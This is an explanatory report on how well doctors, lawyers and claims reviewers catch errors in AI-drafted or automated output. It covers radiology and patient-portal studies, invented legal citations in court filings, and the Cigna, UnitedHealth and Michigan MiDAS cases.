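Newer software drafts reports for radiologists to correct. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) had three radiologists write reports from either a standard template or a draft. GPT-4 produced the drafts to imitate the output of an AI that reads images, and the researchers planted one to three errors in half of them. With the drafts, average reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds to 435. Three radiologists are too few to rule out a modest rise in errors in the final reports.

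The format of the draft may matter. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a reader study in which structured reports, which replace free text with a fixed template, kept radiologists' eyes on the image. Adding AI to these reports improved diagnostic accuracy.

The best evidence from everyday work is a Northwestern University study in which radiologists used AI drafts of x-ray reports. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no decrease in clinical accuracy. But a comparison of finished reports can't show how many of the drafts' errors the radiologists caught.

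## How well do doctors correct AI-written messages and notes?

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to questions patients send through online portals, and researchers have counted the errors that got through review. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers already knew about.

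Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

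At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, and roughly four to eight more edited it but still sent the error. Physicians missed the four errors at similar rates. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, and the average implies that only about 13 missed the typo. This is surprising, because checking a medicine's name is a well-defined task, while recognising ketoacidosis takes clinical judgement.

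Four drafts are a very small sample of the mistakes an AI can make. Testing more physicians on the same drafts would measure more precisely how often they miss those four errors, but it wouldn't show how often they miss others, such as a wrong dose. If one of the four had been an error that everyone caught, the average miss rate would have fallen from two-thirds to half.

Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study also can't show how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. A physician who didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed might have given the old advice without a draft. Physicians may also miss errors at a different rate in practice, since no real patient depended on these replies and as many as four of the 18 drafts contained an error.

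### How often clinicians use drafted replies

In practice, clinicians ignore many of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports, from audit logs, that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% for three other live pilots.

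Real patients may therefore be safer than the experiment suggests, because unsent drafts can't mislead them. But in a simulation that Hu and colleagues describe, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to questions from hypothetical cancer patients would have risked severe harm or death if sent.

But a low use rate doesn't mean that clinicians are catching errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and clinicians use 194. Those 194 could include all 50 faulty drafts or none. If accuracy didn't affect their choice, clinicians would use about 10 faulty drafts, and the number of errors that reached patients would depend on their editing.

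Clinicians have other reasons to ignore a draft. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* mentions the mental effort of reading a constant stream of AI text and poor fit with the way clinicians work. The New York software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages were never answered. A use rate that counts those messages can't exceed 20%, however good the drafts are.

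The time clinicians spend also doesn't show how carefully they check AI drafts. In one trial in the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They may have checked the drafts carefully, or they may only have had more text to read.

A larger study from Dartmouth used 146,000 portal conversations to compare AI drafts with what doctors write. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details. He concludes that they may create as much work as they save. However, physicians quoted second-hand in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) put the saving at about 25% on shorter messages. The study measured how much editing the drafts need, but not whether doctors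 do that editing.

### What edits to visit notes show

Other software, often called an AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The software's vendor supplied edit data for 960 of them. Physicians left 14.9% of those notes unedited, and in the median note they changed 9.0% of the words.

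The physicians also rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. About two-thirds had no errors, so leaving one note in seven unedited could be sensible. But 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, the 960 notes with edit data would include about 51 with such an error. Taylor and colleagues hadn't yet compared the edits with the ratings, so it isn't known how many of those 51 were among the 143 notes that nobody edited.

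The amount of editing is no better as a measure of how well doctors correct drafts. One scribe mistakenly added an instruction to start aspirin to a plan, and deleting it changes only a few words. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data, so they were presumably rewriting text they considered correct.

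Even so, there is good evidence that many clinicians read AI drafts for substance. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the edits and medications in 27.3%, but language style in only 7.2%. The study doesn't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't look for errors that remained. Some of the edits also added detail to a correct statement, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit more when they expect scrutiny from billing staff or lawyers.

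Doctors who are asked about errors can report only the ones they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

### The invented splint

Some evidence points the other way. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five physicians removed them, but the least experienced left them in.

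That result is much better than the portal study's, but it concerns a single error. Even if the six were typical of emergency physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would catch it runs from about 36% to over 99%. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same cases earlier that day, so they could compare the draft with an independent version, which a doctor who uses AI to avoid writing the note wouldn't have.

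The drafts also had six omissions. Of the notes the physicians had written by hand, 58% left out the same items, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. The researchers didn't check whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, so the study gives no detection rate for omissions.

The editing didn't make the notes more correct overall. Three other physicians, who didn't know how each note had been written, rated the drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness before editing and 4.38 after, compared with 4.20 for notes written by hand. The drop after editing is tiny, and the raters often disagreed about correctness, so it isn't good evidence that editing did harm. Speed was the clearer benefit, with the median time per note falling from 69.5 seconds to 32.0.

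### Who corrected the speech-recognition notes?

The most impressive figure for human correction appears in *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes. It reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could affect the patient's care, from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016.

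For each note, the software turned the doctor's dictation into text, a professional medical transcriptionist edited it, and then the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the errors after every stage.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
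| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 427, or 91%. Doctors reduced the remaining 41 by 20, or 49%. So transcriptionists account for about 96% of the improvement, and the figure is mainly evidence about people whose whole job was to correct the text. The doctors' review was still useful, especially since the transcriptionists had probably removed the easiest errors.

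Zhou and colleagues recorded how long each note waited, but not how much time the corrections took. The median note came back from the transcriptionist in about an hour, and the doctor signed it about 23 hours after that. Some doctors evidently read very little before signing. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still had those blanks.

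With an AI scribe, there is usually no transcriptionist between the software and the doctor, so the doctor has to find all the errors herself. A transcriptionist could also compare the text with a recording, which is close to a bounded check. AI scribe products differ in how long they keep recordings, and O'Kane and colleagues say that guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate, so the doctor may have no recording to check against. Even with one, somebody would have to judge which parts of the conversation belong in the note.

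The errors may also look different. The older software once turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", which a reader is likely to find out of place. An AI scribe's mistakes usually read smoothly. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Why missing facts are harder to notice

As in legal briefs, a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is nothing on the page to question. In the ketoacidosis case, every sentence about stomach viruses could have been true even with the omission.

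The measured difference is smaller than this suggests. In the portal study, 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and about 13 missed the typo, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the dictated notes, doctors removed about 24% of the missing-word errors that transcriptionists had left, compared with 41% of the errors caused by unclear speech and 18% of the added words. The notes are a weak test, though, because missing words are often trivial and may matter less than a missing symptom.

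Omissions also seem more common than inventions but less often dangerous. O'Kane and colleagues cite an estimate that AI drafts omit 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the drafts are invented. Of the omissions, 16.7% could cause major harm, compared with 44% of the inventions.

An omission becomes harder to find once the doctor signs the note, because most later readers weren't at the consultation. Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that small errors can compound as other people and AI tools copy, summarise and code signed notes. However, Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the blanks left in 16 dictated notes had carried over into the patients' later records, though the missing word was clinically significant in three of those notes.

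## What does legal work show?

Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes, and a lawyer who files a brief without doing so may lose money, her job or her right to appear in court. A lawyer who cites an invented case almost certainly never looked it up, whereas a doctor who misses the signs of ketoacidosis in a drafted reply may have misjudged a hard case. Invented citations therefore test whether professionals will do an easy check when they risk serious penalties for skipping it.

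### How many have courts found?

The main public record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI, such as a fake case or quotation. Charlotin generally leaves out mere allegations, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

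The database held 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*), 712 that December (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The pace now seems to be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But the fall may shrink as he finds more cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures, including 117 so far for the fourth quarter, from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, which is 232 more than the database held in December 2025. It was then growing by five or six cases a day, so at most 186 of the 232 were added during the rest of that month. Charlotin must have added the others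 in 2026, and he will probably add more for recent quarters too.

In most of these cases, people representing themselves filed the false material, so the cases aren't evidence about professional review. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases in the database by the start of June 2026. About 60% came from people without a lawyer, which leaves roughly 420 from lawyers.

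In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) looked up the lawyers in 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Courts named the AI tool in only 34 cases. They named ChatGPT in 18 of those, and tools from Westlaw, one of the two main US legal research services, in 6.

Pfefferkorn suggests that overwork and a lack of support make lawyers at small firms more likely to rely on AI. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare the 90% figure with small firms' share of all briefs filed, so it doesn't show that their lawyers check less. Lawyers at large firms may make the same mistakes but have colleagues who catch them before filing.

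### From a prosecutor's draft to a judge's order

In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), fake citations got past almost everyone who handled them. Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney on the case, used AI to draft the State's briefs opposing the request and didn't verify the cases they cited. Some didn't exist, and others didn't support the points in the briefs. The district attorney's name was on the briefs too, but nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone else in her office checked them.

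Leslie also used AI to draft an order for the trial judge. On September 12, 2025, the judge refused Payne a new trial in an order that Leslie had largely prepared and that contained at least nine faulty citations. When Payne appealed, Leslie filed another brief with faulty citations and later withdrew nine of its authorities.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the hearing that March. After both sides finished arguing, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the cited cases didn't exist. She replied that she didn't believe the State had put those citations in the order. Nine days later, she admitted using AI without verifying the citations and identified twelve more bad ones. After looking more closely at the State's filings, Payne's appeal lawyer told the newspaper that AI had clearly produced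 them, which suggests that he hadn't noticed earlier either.

So Leslie, her office, the trial judge and probably the defence all missed the bad citations, which the justices caught six months after the judge's order. At three minutes each, the figure in the earlier example of a brief, anyone could have looked up the nine citations in about half an hour and found that several led to no source.

The justices cancelled the order, barred both sides' lawyers from drafting its replacement and suspended Leslie from practising in their court for six months. They also reprimanded the district attorney's office. Two justices objected to the reprimand because a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". Relying on staff may be a sensible way to run an office, but it means the district attorney's name on a brief was no evidence that she had checked it.

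The case also shows how long an error can stay out of the database. Pfefferkorn found no US cases involving prosecutors up to October 2025, although Leslie's citations were already in a court order by then.

A fake case in a court ruling can mislead even lawyers who check citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, lawyers cited an invented case, and in 2023 the New York judge attached its text to his ruling to show what they had cited. UNC Law Library recounts that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported the text, so a lawyer who looked up the fake case would have found it. They removed it within days. Only one other court has cited the fake case since, as a warning about fakes.

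### Reviewers who relied on each other

More reviewers should help if each one looks up the cases. If three reviewers each do this half the time, independently, all three will skip it only one time in eight. But if each assumes that someone else has done it, the extra reviewers add nothing.

Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois brief from a firm of about 440 lawyers. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of it and included a case that didn't exist. She told the court she had known other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead lawyer said he didn't think his final review included checking the cases. The opposing lawyers found the fake case, then identified 14 places where cited cases didn't support the brief's claims. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

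The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously", and the partner had published on the dangers of using AI without verification. The policy made everyone responsible for careful work, but apparently no one was assigned to look up the 58 cases in the brief.

The last person to sign may also have too little time to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

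Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 that contained AI errors. In letters about the errors, Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's rules, and Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both judges said that their staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation checks, but had released an early draft by mistake. Lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors in both cases.

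If the judges' accounts are right, the courts issued these rulings under the judges' names without the review that people assume a ruling has had, so the cases aren't evidence of how well that review works. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases.

Sometimes a reviewer catches the errors but the correction fails. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to fix them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. In a New York case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but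 never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 didn't exist. After he filed more false citations despite warnings, the judge ruled against his client by default.

These cases show that neither personal penalties nor adding more people guarantees that anyone will do even an easy check. They can't show how often legal review fails.

### Real cases that don't support the point

A lawyer can confirm that every case in a brief exists and still misstate the law. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered briefs by Steven Howe, a lawyer with a clean 40-year record. On his instructions, a staff member uploaded documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it.

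Three of the brief's quotations were false, although the authorities they were attributed to were real. The brief also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Searching the sources for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations in minutes. Howe would have had to read part of the *Washington* decision to discover the other mistake. He worked on the draft for six hours without doing either properly, so time spent on a document is a poor measure of how carefully someone has checked it.

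The judges first grew suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They took Howe off the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

An expert may miss a false citation because the legal point it supports is correct. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina considered a brief by Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience. He testified that he had used AI to catch up after saving another document over his draft. The brief attributed invented quotations and rulings to real cases, and it cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Yet the court found his legal arguments valid. A reader who knew the law but didn't check the citations might have found nothing wrong. The opposing party caught the errors by comparing the brief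 with its sources.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database, of which 933 (42%) involved a real authority that didn't support the point. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the company LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 individual errors, in which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented citations may be the most common partly because they are the easiest errors to prove. The true share of misdescriptions is higher if courts overlook them more often than invented citations.

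Lawyers who use specialist tools report the same problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reports that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that don't establish the point they're cited for. In one of the defender's examples, a tool's answer might state that Missouri courts are split on temporary insanity and cite a case that doesn't say so.

AI may produce such errors when it can't find the right case. Demir gave six language models 5,314 passages from court opinions and asked them to choose from a list what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar decision from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". The models chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most of the models were inexpensive and ran on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better.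 A lawyer who receives such an answer sees a real case on a related subject and has no obvious sign that it is the wrong one.

A lawyer who has read a cited case may still need to judge whether it supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings. For example, an accurate quotation from a California ruling may give little support to an argument about Texas law.

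### Authorities left out

Omissions hardly appear in the record. Charlotin's categories cover invented material, false quotations, misrepresentations and outdated advice, such as reliance on an overturned case. Relying on an overturned case can involve an omission, because the brief leaves out the later decision that overturned it. But no category covers a brief that cites only valid, relevant cases and omits the one that should have decided the matter.

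Courts therefore have plenty of evidence about invented cases, which are the easiest error to find, and almost none about omitted cases, which take the most work to find. If AI drafts omitted important cases as often as they invented fake ones, the database would look much the same. The opposing side has a strong reason to find an omission that hurts it, but it might just cite the missing case in its reply, and the judge would then have no reason to write about AI.

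### How often do legal research tools err?

The best-known measurement of commercial tools is now old. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI research tools with access to legal databases gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Demir notes that suppliers had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. He also cites another study in which general-purpose models erred at least 58% of the time.

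Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report newer results in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested eight experimental systems, which search legal texts before answering, on 317 questions about EU data-protection rules and Luxembourg civil law. Depending on the system and the set of questions, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support, and 5% to 28% contained at least one that it contradicted. The systems weren't commercial products, and the newest model in them was GPT-5, so the figures are also a poor guide to the latest tools.

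A tool can get nearly every claim right and still produce many faulty answers. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

On the data-protection questions, the most accurate system made about 18 claims per answer, and 1.5% of its claims were wrong. The formula predicts an error in about 24% of answers, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues measured. If 1% of an AI's citations are wrong, about 45% of briefs with 60 citations will contain at least one wrong citation. A lawyer who samples ten of the 60 will usually find nothing wrong, even in a brief that contains an error.

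Newer models may invent fewer sources. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, in which the newest models almost never made up academic references. The analysis had not been peer reviewed and didn't test legal citations. Demir, however, cites work in which GPT-5.1, now an older model, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. If invented cases become rare, checking that a case exists will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, and lawyers will have to rely more on reading the cases.

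All of these figures describe the AI's output before a lawyer reviews it. A tool that errs in 2% of its answers could put more errors into court filings than one that errs in a third, if lawyers checked everything from the second tool and nothing from the first.

### What court cases can't show

Nobody has a count of the AI-assisted briefs that lawyers checked properly. Charlotin told Hiltzik, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." Even a lawyer who gets caught may not appear in the database if she corrects the brief before a judge writes about it.

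Without that count, people can look at the same database and reach opposite conclusions. In February 2026, when the database listed 239 US cases involving lawyers, the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin told Robert in November that there weren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, since a few hundred cases would be a tiny share of the briefs American lawyers file. But nobody knows how many AI drafts contained an invented case before lawyers checked them, so we can't tell how well lawyers check.

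### Document review, where lawyers can count what they missed

Lawyers have better evidence on their own performance in document review, because they can use random samples to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that a search found. They also need to measure precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, because a search that selects every document has 100% recall.

Blair and Maron's 1985 train-accident experiment showed that lawyers can greatly overestimate the share of relevant documents they have found. Grossman and Cormack later found that software-assisted review could match exhaustive review by people. But exhaustive human review is a weaker standard than it sounds, since people often miss nearly half of the relevant documents.

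Comparing software with people is a fairer test of AI assistance than listing failures, because both are judged on the same documents by the same standard.

Researchers could similarly draw a random sample of briefs from court files, including some from before ChatGPT, and check every citation. That would show how many errors reach the courts and whether AI has increased them. To learn how many errors lawyers catch, researchers would also need the AI's original drafts, which law firms have little reason to share. Even with those drafts, omissions would be hard to identify because there is no clear limit to the case law a brief could cite.

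## What does insurance and benefits claims handling show?

In late 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had low vitamin D. Cigna, which administered his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary". *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reports that the Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

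A lawyer who skips a citation check risks her own career, but a doctor who reviews refusals for an insurer works for a company that may save money when she agrees with the software. The company also decides how much time she gets. Poor review in claims handling may therefore reflect how the employer designed the job more than what a careful person could catch.

### How Cigna's doctors approved refusals

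Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica describes it from company documents and interviews with former employees. Software checks each claim against Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure matches the diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the software sends the claim to a company doctor, who signs refusals electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

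PxDx applies fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, so it isn't AI in the sense that the mammography software and the drafting tools are. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", although comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense. The case is still relevant because the doctors' work could be the same if a learned model had picked the claims to refuse.

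Internal spreadsheets showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. At five minutes per claim, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time over two months.

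In 1.2 seconds, a doctor could at best glance at the two codes, which the software has already compared. To decide whether a patient needed a test, the doctor would have to read about the patient. In van Terheyden's case, the software may have applied Cigna's list correctly, and the mistake may have been an omission from the list. His first appeal failed because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

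ProPublica doesn't report how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right about nearly all of them, few refusals were wrong, but not because doctors signed them.

### Cigna's reply and the 2025 ruling

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. Ron Howrigon, another former executive, didn't accept that PxDx was built to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

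In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That description doesn't mention the patient's medical records, and Cigna hasn't claimed that doctors routinely read them.

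Patients sued in California in July 2023. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the suit go ahead. At that stage a judge generally has to assume that what the plaintiffs say is true, so most of the ruling isn't a finding about what Cigna did. The main points have different standing:

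| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
| Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per refusal | ProPublica reported it from internal documents, and Cigna disputes it |
| PxDx, and not a doctor, decided the claims | The plaintiffs allege it, and Cigna denies it |
| PxDx did not review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs | Drozd found this on the evidence before him |
| A doctor who only "pushes the button" doesn't satisfy a plan that promises a medical director's decision | Drozd ruled this as a matter of interpretation |

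The last point matters most for sign-off. Cigna argued that it kept its promise because doctors used the system. Drozd replied that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, and that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, can't even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms of their plans that covered the treatments. In a later summary, Cigna said he also found that the plaintiffs couldn't point to anything in their plans that prohibits a system like PxDx. That goes beyond the ruling, which let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that Cigna's use of PxDx broke the plans' terms.

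The case has not reached trial. According to a *Joint Stipulation* from August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked to move the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of a class of patients to October 29, 2026. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Nobody has established in court how the doctors reviewed these claims, and even a win for the plaintiffs might not show how many refusals were wrong.

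### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

A second lawsuit concerns a model that does make predictions. nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the model to cut off payment for nursing-home care against doctors' advice and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. They also allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, but staff would have more room for judgement if the target applied to the average across many patients.

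According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but too few patients appeal for this to give the error rate for all refusals. PBS, citing federal data, put appeals at about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that US insurers issued in 2021. A member of Congress made a similar inference about Cigna's PxDx refusals from an 80% reversal rate for refused requests to approve treatment in advance, but in her letter, which ProPublica reported, she added the condition "if these figures are at all illustrative."

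UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services arm, said the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. That could be literally true even if the tool heavily influences those determinations. If a care coordinator recommends ending coverage on the date the tool predicted and a doctor approves, the doctor has formally made the determination.

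Law360 reported that in February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the suit to continue. He threw out several claims because federal law overrides them, but kept those about the insurer's contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The latest substantial ruling is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. These could show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with the model, which a log of their decisions would not show. The magistrate judge postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage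 decisions.

She also cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but other changes at the company could also have contributed to it, and it doesn't show that the extra refusals were wrong. In August 2026, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs had not yet submitted their expert reports or asked to represent a class.

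### Michigan's fraud findings

Public agencies have produced better numbers. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. It could then find them guilty of fraud, even if they had only failed to answer, without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty was four times the money in dispute, on top of repayment.

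After lawsuits and public criticism, the agency re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Charette (2018) gives the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings re-examined | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% is a residual error rate, so it leaves out any accusations that staff dropped. We therefore can't conclude from the table that people caught about half of the errors.

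If 85 of every 100 accusations that reached staff were false, the same share as in the automated cases, staff would have had to drop about 73 of those 85 (86%) to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44%. This assumes they kept all 15 true accusations. But staff may have received different cases, such as those where the claimant had answered the questionnaire. If only 44% of the accusations in those cases were false, staff could have produced the same figure without catching any errors.

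The review is therefore consistent with a detection rate anywhere from zero to 86%, or higher if the cases that reached staff were even worse than the automated ones. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a few keystrokes. But the table does show that a person's involvement did not guarantee a sound decision, since roughly 10,000 people were wrongly found to have committed fraud in cases that an employee had handled.

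### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

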